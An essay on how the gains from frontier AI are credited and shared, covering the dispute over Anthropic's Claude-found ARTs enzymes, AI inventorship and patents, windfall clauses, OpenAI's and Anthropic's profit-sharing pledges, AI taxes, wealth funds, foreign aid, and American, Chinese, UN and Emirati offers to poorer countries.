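On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, beside a repeating DNA pattern. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed the pattern. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Anthropic has not shown that it can edit genes.

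Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries CNN's report, quotes him calling it "essentially the same finding". He had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes.

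The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story, gives both sides in more detail. Anthropic says it knew of no earlier published work on the system, had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and did not let its biologists read those transcripts. It accepts that others had identified the enzyme and claims credit only for the pattern beside it. Mestre replies that his team found the pattern more than a year earlier, partly by analysing the same public data that Claude used. He does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

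The evidence fits Mestre's preferred explanation at least as well as it fits a leak. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of the enzymes to start from, and several of the scientists are experts in the field. Another biologist, Seth Shipman, said many people already knew about these systems, so Anthropic's team may have learned of them in ordinary ways. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing its prompts and the agents' records.

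Whatever happened, scientists now have a reason to be careful. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 to let it train on the chats of users who allow it, so outsiders have to take the company's word for what it did. Mestre is moving his projects to other models. Scientists who fear being overtaken may stop using the best tools or stop telling anyone about unpublished work, and either would slow science.

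### Who owns a discovery that AI made

Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that only a human can be an inventor, and the European Patent Office takes the same view. The cases concerned applications by Stephen Thaler, who named his AI system as the inventor. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an application deserves one. An invention made with AI can still be patented if a person made the inventive contribution. Since November 2025 the US patent office has treated AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asked whether a person conceived the invention.

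A company that credits its AI with a discovery may therefore weaken its own claim to a patent. Anthropic said that Claude had taken the first steps of a discovery by itself, with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. The less those scientists contributed, the harder it would be for Anthropic to patent what Claude found. ReNegade Therapeutics, a company Mestre once advised, may have a better claim, because in 2023 it filed for a patent on a group of enzymes that included his and named him as a co-inventor.

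A company can keep an unpatentable discovery secret, so the rule about inventors doesn't necessarily put AI's discoveries in the public domain. A patent at least requires its owner to publish the discovery. A drug candidate that anyone can use may not benefit anyone, because few companies will pay for clinical trials without some protection from competitors. Mathematical results are simpler because nobody can patent a theorem, so OpenAI gave up no royalties by publishing 722 papers.

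Customers mostly own what AI produces for them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms in 2025 gave the customer whatever rights the company had in the output. OpenAI also warned that other people might receive similar output and would own theirs. Customers could not use the output to build competing models. These terms settle ownership between the company and its customer, but they can't make an invention patentable or protect the customer if someone else finds the same thing.

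AI companies may want a share of the value their largest customers create. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that as AI entered fields such as drug discovery, licensing and intellectual property agreements would let the company share in the value its AI created. A university laboratory in a poor country could afford a much stronger model if it paid nothing until it sold a drug, but some of the income from a local discovery would then go abroad. A fair contract would cap the company's share and exempt cheap sales of essential medicines.

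Companies also make their own discoveries to sell or give away. R&D World reports that Anthropic paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person company that builds AI for drug development, and plans an in-house programme on neglected diseases that drug companies would not pursue. These diseases mostly affect people who cannot pay much, so Anthropic would lose little revenue by letting any manufacturer make the resulting drugs. It could promise this before it has a successful drug to protect.

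### How much companies still publish

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI used it to build the model behind ChatGPT. Companies have since become more secretive about how they build frontier AI. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its researchers wait six months before publishing some work on generative AI.

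The best measurement, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, covers companies' openness about their models in general, including training data, computing and effects on users. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score the main developers out of 100. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

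Some companies that are behind in AI still publish their methods. DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning model R1 in a paper that *Nature* published in 2025, and several Chinese companies publish detailed reports with their weights. Academic researchers and rivals learn a great deal from these publications. As with open weights, the companies may publish less if they take the lead.

### What openness would cost

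In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described the sharing of findings as a basic norm of science. Scientists give up ownership of their findings in return for recognition. Both September disputes were so bitter because a company that publishes a result without giving proper credit takes away the only reward most scientists get for their findings.

A leader could follow most of this norm without spending much or helping rivals much. Citing earlier work and paying people to explain a proof would cost far less than the computing did. Publishing prompts, running times and failures might help a rival a little. Full records of a model's reasoning would help more, since a rival could train on them, so AGMAI sensibly asked only for summaries. Training methods are the exception, because publishing them could help rivals a lot, as Google's experience with the transformer suggests.

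Companies should delay publishing some discoveries, such as flaws in widely used software, for safety reasons. But a theorem about fluids endangers nobody, and a company that delays publishing one is protecting its publicity.

Even the news that a problem is solvable is useful in a race. OpenAI put thousands of agents to work in response to a rumour. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the company's model had solved more than 100 open problems, about two weeks before anyone else could read the proofs. Meanwhile, mathematicians hurried to publish their own work without knowing which problems were on the list. OpenAI could have published the list that day and the proofs when they were ready, and would have lost only some surprise.

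## Can the profits of leading companies be shared?

Sharing money would reduce an AI company's lead less than sharing anything else, and the recipients can spend the money on whatever they need most.

Companies still resist sharing, mainly because they could spend the money on chips instead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the company's share prospectus, quotes figures showing that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025 and took in $4.6 billion. Anything it gave away that year would have come from its investors, and a rival that gave nothing could have bought more compute. The best-known proposal therefore asks companies to promise the money now and pay it only if they become extremely rich.

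### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out a company's promise to share windfall profits as a binding contract. They define a windfall by comparing a company's profit with world output, because a profit that looks enormous today might look ordinary if AI made everyone much richer. Their rough threshold is a yearly pre-tax profit of 1% of world output.

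As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. The dollar amounts below assume world output of about $120 trillion a year.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Part of that slice given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
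| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these bands as an illustration and expect others to improve them. The 1% rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below a typical corporate tax rate. When they wrote, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, and they found no company in history that had reached the 20% band.

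The 1% band raises little money, but a company that has paid small sums for several years will find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be legally bound. The people who distribute the money also get some practice before the sums become large.

### What a profit of $1 trillion would yield

Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $1 trillion in a year. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the remaining $880 billion, so it pays $8.8 billion and keeps more than 99% of its profit.

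Each person on Earth would get about a dollar if $8.8 billion were shared equally. The money would do much more if it were spent on a few things, since it is about sixty times what the International Atomic Energy Agency's aid programme had in 2024. It would still be a small gift from a profit far larger than any company has ever made.

The gift is small because a profit of $1 trillion falls just short of the 20% band. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output, would owe about $251 billion, which is 28 times as much on 2.4 times the profit.

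The bands also apply to each company separately. If three companies made $800 billion each, their combined profit would be the same $2.4 trillion, but each would owe only $6.8 billion, or about $20 billion in total. The illustrative clause therefore suits a case where one company wins outright, and would raise little from a close race like the present one. Applying the bands to the signatories' combined profits would solve this, but each company would then owe more when its rivals did well.

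Today's leading companies are far from owing a first payment. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, its profit would be about $7.4 billion a year, which would have to grow sixteenfold before the company owed anything.

### Why a company might sign before it is rich

A large company can afford to promise a share of profits it is unlikely to earn. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it signed the promise and earned that much, it would owe $488 billion a year, in 2010 dollars. They discount the payments by taking off a tenth for each year, then multiply by the 1% chance. This puts the cost of signing at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The more usual method of discounting, dividing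 by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large company could still afford.

A company that signs a windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits, would benefit immediately. It could recruit researchers who want to work for a responsible employer, and governments would have less reason to seize or heavily tax its profits later. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) finds, using a game-theoretic model, that a clause can leave every company better off on average if they sign before any of them has a clear lead.

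The cost of signing a windfall clause rises steeply as success becomes more likely. For a company that sees a one-in-ten chance of earning 2% of world output every year, starting in ten years, signing would cost about $106 billion today with the usual discounting. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as a windfall came into view, and this may already have happened with the leading companies. None of them appears to have signed one.

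### Whether a clause would hold

Directors have a duty to their shareholders, so a shareholder might ask a court to cancel a company's promise to share its profits. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely second-guess a company's gifts but do require them to be reasonable. The courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A company whose profits reached far into the band where it must give 20% would owe more than that.

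O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when one valuation put the company at only $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. Paying him that sum in 2005 would have been absurd, but granting the options was a reasonable gamble. The argument is good for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but weaker for one that expects a windfall. OpenAI and Anthropic still have more freedom than most companies, because their legal form already requires directors to weigh the public interest.

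A company could also try to avoid paying. Moving profits to a subsidiary would not work if the contract covered the whole corporate group. Spending the profits is harder to prevent, because a company in a race has good reasons to spend nearly everything it earns on compute. By thezvi's count, Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion this way. Basing payments on the company's market value would avoid this problem, but the company might then owe cash in a year when it had made none. Giving away shares avoids both problems, and OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to do this.

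### OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

OpenAI's charter promises "broadly distributed benefits" without giving an amount, but the company once had a specific rule for sharing profits. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and in 2019 created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

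OpenAI gave up its profit cap in its 2025 restructuring. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company instead, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation's board still controls the business.

Whether this exchange was good for the public depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose the caps on all investors and employees had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $1.2 trillion, the non-profit would have received $200 billion under the caps and would receive $312 billion with its 26% stake. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps and would receive $1.3 trillion with its stake. The non-profit would do better under the caps once the company was worth more than about 1.35 times their total. It therefore gained if OpenAI has ordinary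 success and lost if there is a windfall, which seems to be the case that matters most for "broadly distributed benefits". The non-profit also holds rights to more shares, which would make up part of the loss.

The OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held, though the comparison is a little unfair because the foundation received its stake only in October. It has since promised to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on areas such as medical research, jobs and community programmes, and $25 billion eventually, without setting a date. American private foundations normally have to spend about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more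 than $8 billion for a fund this size.

OpenAI's non-profit has a poor earlier record. Its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted there, cautions that it's impossible to tell from tax forms whether OpenAI's products themselves serve humanity.

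### What Anthropic has promised

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Soon afterwards it listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made the 5% worth $75 billion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Including employee pledges and the company's matching contributions, Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20% of its shares, or about $300 billion.

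If the recipients spent 4% of that each year, they would spend $12 billion, more than the $8.8 billion the illustrative windfall clause would take from a $1 trillion profit. The amount depends on the share price, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, report that the fund would receive another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed starting point. This is the closest thing to a windfall clause that any leading AI company has announced, but the terms are still vague. If the company's value rose tenfold, the fund's stake would reach 15% if each 50% step built on the last, or 41% if Anthropic measured every step from the starting value. In either case, the board can decide not to add the shares.

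Outsiders will have little control over any of this. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic and will hold non-voting shares. Anthropic's October securities filing also gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A separate trust elects most of the board, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors must follow Anthropic's public-benefit purpose even if someone without that commitment gains control of the trust's shares. These rules protect the company's mission from investors, and the filing warns investors that the mission may cost them money. But the rules do not give a farmer in Malawi any claim on the fund.

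Public benefit status doesn't fill that gap. Experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

Neither company has fixed a share for people abroad. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said its fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations". Anthropic gave AI's effect on workers as an example of what the fund might address. At least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Some of the money could easily go abroad. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, has spent months preparing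 for larger donations and arranged to supply more phones at about $15 each.

### Taxing the use of AI

A voluntary promise depends on whoever makes it, and the Cali Fund shows how little companies may pay when they don't have to. An alternative is to tax the profits. In an earlier, shorter paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) accept that taxation might be better overall. They defend the clause because a company can adopt it by signing, without the political majority that a large tax reform needs, and because it could send money abroad, while governments mostly spend taxes at home.

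Three public routes deal with the problem of borders in different ways:

| Route | Who collects | Does the money cross borders? | What stops a company or state from leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use | The government of the country where the user is | It doesn't need to | Moving the servers does not avoid the tax |
| Public wealth fund | The government that owns the shares | Only if that country's law says so | The fund keeps its shares wherever the company goes |
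| Larger aid budgets | Donor governments, from all taxpayers | Yes, mostly | Nothing stops a state from cutting its budget |

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the tokens that customers pay for. If a customer's bill is $1 and the tax is 10%, the AI company pays 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. Kenya could collect the tax from an American company that has no office or data centre there. By contrast, a tax on profits encourages a company to record its profits in a country with low taxes.

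The firm that runs the data centre would count the tokens and report the tax. Because an AI company could understate the number, an auditor would first compare the reported count with the data centre's records. If that failed, the company would pay a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model from the inside. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods don't work reliably yet, so for now governments would need the inspections, which companies will resist because they expose trade secrets.

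The tax would also raise little in poor countries. India's use of Claude was about a quarter of what would be expected for its working-age population. If Anthropic's income were proportional to use, about 5% of it, or $3.4 billion a year at the latest rate, would come from India. A 10% tax would raise about $340 million, or less than 25 cents per Indian. The actual amount would be lower because free users have no bill to tax, and Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI sales between businesses.

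That exemption fits poorly with the purpose of the tax. Irwin and colleagues want to make up for the income tax that governments lose when machines replace workers, but most of that replacement happens in businesses. Taxing business use would raise far more revenue, though it could slow adoption in countries that are already behind.

Companies would probably pass part of the tax on to their customers. A month of moderate use of Anthropic's strongest public model already costs 45% of monthly GDP per head in Ethiopia, and a 10% tax passed on in full would add 4.5 percentage points. Students and small firms in poor countries would then bear part of a tax meant to give those countries a share of a foreign company's profits.

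Users could also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on their own machines, since no company would bill them. The United States might object that the tax was pushing customers towards Chinese models. It threatened European countries with tariffs when they introduced digital services taxes, which fell mainly on American companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, as the EU does. A small country acting alone would have little protection, and a company might stop serving it.

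### Public wealth funds

Norway puts its oil income into a state investment fund, which O'Keefe and colleagues valued at over $1 trillion in 2020. A public wealth fund for AI would hold shares in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens or into the budget. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund on 1 June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed the plan among political developments that could matter to Anthropic's investors.

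A government can get the shares in several ways. It can buy them, in which case taxpayers pay the full price and take the risk. It can ask for them in return for subsidies, as the United States did in 2025 when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Or it can require companies to issue new shares to the fund. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, but the company would lose no cash and could go on buying chips. This is an advantage over a tax for a government that wants its companies to keep leading.

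A company could not easily escape a levy paid in shares by moving its headquarters abroad afterwards, because the fund would still own part of it. Companies would have more reason to move before the law took effect than after. American companies would find this difficult, because their staff, data centres and largest customers are mostly in the United States and the US government controls exports of their technology.

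Ownership would also give the government a reason to protect the companies' profits. It might hesitate to impose an expensive safety rule or to let in a cheaper foreign rival if voters' dividends depended on the share price.

Countries without AI companies can buy shares too, once the companies have listed. Norway's fund invests across the world's stock markets, so Norwegians can profit from AI without having a leading laboratory. Poor countries can't afford many shares. One-thousandth of Anthropic would cost $1.5 billion, roughly a tenth of Malawi's annual output. A leading country could give poor countries shares, and an international body such as the UN's proposed fund could hold them. No government has offered any.

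### The record on aid

Governments already send tax money abroad as foreign aid. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income. In 2024 the members of the OECD's aid committee, which includes most rich donors, gave about $212 billion, or 0.33% of their combined income. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met the target. The United States gave the most money but only about 0.22% of its income. In 2025 it closed its main aid agency, and Britain, France and Germany cut their aid budgets.

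If all these countries had met the aid target in 2024, they would have given about $238 billion more in aid. That is 27 times what the windfall clause would yield on a profit of $1 trillion, and nearly 20 times what a 4% yearly payout from all of Anthropic's pledges would provide. Governments could give this aid without inventing anything or waiting for a company to become rich. But most have never met the target in more than fifty years, so a plan that relies on larger aid budgets has the best mechanism but the weakest record of political support.

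Aid has one advantage as a way to share the gains from AI. The target is a share of national income, so a country that kept to it would give more as AI made it richer. If AI raised American income by a tenth, or about $3 trillion, the United States would give about $21 billion more a year at the target rate, but less than $7 billion more at its 2024 rate.

### Dividends for citizens only

The most popular plans for sharing AI profits will probably keep the money in the company's home country. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and politicians of both parties have been reluctant to change it. When Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. He didn't specify which country's public, but an American dividend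 would be the easiest to arrange because the government already has a list of taxpayers and the power to make companies pay.

There is a fair case for paying American citizens a dividend. American workers may lose their jobs to AI systems, and American taxpayers funded much of the early research. The dividend could also win the votes needed to tax AI companies at all. However, 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. Many of them will lose work to the same systems, and *Democratising AI* (2023) counts compensation for the people behind the training data as one reason to distribute AI profits widely.

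Once a dividend exists, sending part of it abroad means taking money from voters who already count on it. Setting aside a small part for other countries would be much easier in the law that creates the fund, before anyone has received a payment. Norway reserves its oil fund for its own citizens, present and future, and still gave about 1% of its national income in aid in 2024.

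## What do the United States, China and the United Nations offer other countries?

Most plans to share AI profits would benefit people in the country that earns them. For everyone else, what governments are willing to sell, lend or give matters more at present. The United States has a programme to help its companies export AI. China offers training and free models, and has founded an international organisation in Shanghai. Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, but it has very little money for AI.

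### The American export programme

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In July President Trump signed an order to promote AI exports. The order's stated aims are to "secure our continued technological dominance" and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

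Under the order, groups of companies apply to the Commerce Department with a complete package of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for a purpose such as health care or farming. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, the chosen companies get faster decisions on export licences, priority for federal credit, American officials who promote their bids to foreign governments, and coordination between agencies. All of this support goes to the seller, and although a foreign health ministry may get a cheaper loan or a shorter wait, it still pays for the package.

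The administration expects exports to preserve the American lead. Foreign customers bring in revenue that companies can spend on the next model. Programmers abroad learn American tools and ministries reorganise their work around them, so changing supplier becomes expensive. Sales also take business from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. The White House's AI action plan, from the same month, offers the technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", so the offer depends partly on political alignment.

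This reasoning is sound, but it depends on customers trusting the supplier. The export order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, damaged that trust. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios the order showed that officials no longer considered the export strategy relevant. An unnamed industry source expected foreign buyers to find it harder to commit to American AI. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the order might be a one-off, but still expected companies to need a contingency plan in case part of their package suddenly became unavailable.

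Applications for the programme closed on 30 June 2026, almost a year after Trump signed the export order and the same day Washington lifted the controls on Anthropic. Most American AI used abroad still arrives through ordinary commerce. The closest thing to a gift is the Tech Corps, which the White House announced in February 2026. The Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, would send people with technical skills to help countries adopt American AI.

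### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Governments join by signing a non-binding declaration. Ten signed around a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. Several of the newcomers control something the supply chain needs. Argentina and Chile have lithium, the Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and Panama has its canal.

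In July the department invited bids for three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in all. The money would fund a system that certifies where chips and critical minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with Panama's ports. The system may help Panama earn more from shipping and would probably make chips harder to smuggle, but it would not give Panamanians any AI.

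At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", agreeing on a pro-growth approach to AI. The June export order was still in force then, so citizens of the 34 other countries could not use Anthropic's strongest public model.

### What Xi Jinping promised

President Xi made China's main promises at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and give 30 countries access to a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the system is called Mazu and that China will also work with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to set up centres for applying AI.

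The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year, or between seven and eight for each of the 134 members of the G-77. The International Atomic Energy Agency trained more than three times as many people in 2024 alone. A place could still matter a lot if it went to the official who will decide what a country buys, and China would gain from that too.

The weather system is probably the most useful of the promises. A model that already forecasts storms for one region costs little to run for another, and sharing it gives a rival nothing of military or commercial importance. Even people who think a country should put its own citizens first accept a duty to give this kind of help. How many deaths the system prevents will depend on radios, roads and shelters.

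China's government published an action plan on AI cooperation on the same day. The plan covers eight areas, including access to computing power, open-source development and training, but China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) gives no budget or deadline for any of them. An earlier plan, which Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces, had already called AI "an international public good". There is some evidence of delivery in the yearly collection of cooperation projects that China's planning commission publishes. The 2026 edition has ten projects, covering more than 20 countries, but the government picked them as its best cases, so they don't show how its other projects went.

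China's largest contribution so far has been the open-weight models its companies released, mostly for their own reasons. Beijing may soon restrict these models.

### What members of the Shanghai organisation agree to

The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) outside the UN system. They included ten African and twelve Asian countries (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Eight more signed two weeks later, among them Vietnam, Tanzania, Togo and Sudan (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The signatories therefore include many poorer countries that have little to contribute to a chip supply chain.

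Under the agreement, members are to follow the principles of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The organisation's main functions are to align technical standards, make different systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states. Six RCC members signed the agreement. Kazakhstan's government also lists narrowing the technological gap between countries as an aim, and limits the cooperation to civilian uses (Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*).

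None of these official descriptions includes a membership fee, or an amount of computing power or a technology that any member must hand over. As its founders describe it, the agreement obliges them to cooperate through an organisation, but leaves the sharing of benefits about as unspecified as article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the sharing of nuclear technology.

The organisation's work on standards may matter most. If it writes its standards around Chinese products, ministries in member countries will find it easier to keep buying Chinese. If the standards instead let any compliant system read the same records and answer the same requests, a ministry could replace a Chinese model with an American or local one. The United States has a similar interest in shaping standards, and Trump's order aims to spread American ones.

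China was the first country to ratify the agreement, in early November. By then the World AI Cooperation Organisation had 38 founding members, and China's foreign ministry was still promising to get it running (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Russia's government accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November (Klerk.ru, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*).

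### What the United Nations can do

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, and asked the secretary-general to propose voluntary ways to pay for AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries.

The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations came from 163 countries. The organisers had spent six months consulting governments, companies, academics and campaign groups, who sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (the skills, institutions and equipment a country needs to use and build AI) first. Most of the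 other groups put safety first. The submissions are not a representative sample, but they suggest that many governments see being left behind as the more immediate danger.

In their summary, the co-chairs stress the need to move beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. They also record calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, but the summary does not commit anyone to pay. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 and currently has no mandate to meet after that.

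India had already tried to get agreement on access at its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that included a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources and support local innovation. The United States had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris, but the Indian charter is voluntary and non-binding, so neither country had to change what it was doing.

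António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked at the New Delhi summit for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. The fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $3 billion in about 16 days. Five months after the summit, in Shanghai, Guterres was still saying that the UN would soon propose a specific fund. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will have to leave most of the fundraising to his successor.

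In late November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, alongside a meeting of the UN's scientific panel. Mottley is known for the Bridgetown Initiative, an earlier campaign for cheaper finance for countries exposed to climate disasters. *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM, describes discussions about opportunities and safe adoption, and a speech in which the Emirati minister presented her country's AI models. It does not mention pledges to the fund.

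### Other lenders, and what has arrived

The United Arab Emirates is becoming a third supplier. In November 2025 it announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, and a year later more than a tenth of that was in use, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The Emirates' export finance office runs the scheme and can lend to African governments that buy Emirati products. Much of the early interest came from Emirati companies looking for finance. An African government that borrows through the scheme takes on debt, but gets a data centre or a health system sooner than it otherwise could.

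iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery* describes a larger plan. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme aim to coordinate $1 billion a year for ten years, or about 65 cents a year for each person in Africa. Coordinating money is easier than providing it, and the partners say governments and investors already have the capital. They also say the plan could contribute to 25 million jobs by 2035. That would be $400 per job, so the plan could account for only a small part of what it takes to create them.

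| Offer | Money or quantity | Main terms | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI exports programme | Federal credit for sellers | The customer buys an American package | Applications closed on 30 June 2026 |
| Pax Silica | At most $150 million in three agreements | A non-binding declaration on supply chains | 24 signatories in June; pilot planned in Panama |
| Xi's promises | 5,000 training places; weather warnings for 30 countries | Not published | Training due over five years |
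| WAICO | No published sum | Cooperation on standards, open source and civilian AI | 38 founders; China was still setting it up in November |
| UN Global Fund on AI | Target of $3 billion | Voluntary contributions | Formal proposal still to come in July |
| Emirati initiative for Africa | $1 billion | Finance for Emirati exports | More than a tenth in use in November |
| African Development Bank and UNDP | $1 billion a year for ten years | Projects that investors will finance | Five countries to start, 20 by the end of 2027 |

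Of the sums here, only the Emirati money has reached projects in any quantity.

### What the recipients ask for

Governments in poorer countries want to build AI as well as use it. The African Union's 2024 continental strategy calls on its members to develop their own datasets, computing platforms and skills. In Kigali the following year, African governments proposed an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion. That is six times what the development bank and the UN hope to coordinate, and twenty times the target Guterres set for the entire developing world. At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power, and said that AI should not become a geopolitical divide. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, made a narrower request for AI to help fight the online fraud and human trafficking that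 plague his region.

Some suppliers have adopted the same language. Mansoor Al Mansoori of G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, told a forum in November that development meant creating things countries could build on for generations, rather than transferring technology. Whether G42's contracts do this depends on who owns the data, who trains the staff, and whether customers can keep the systems running without the company.

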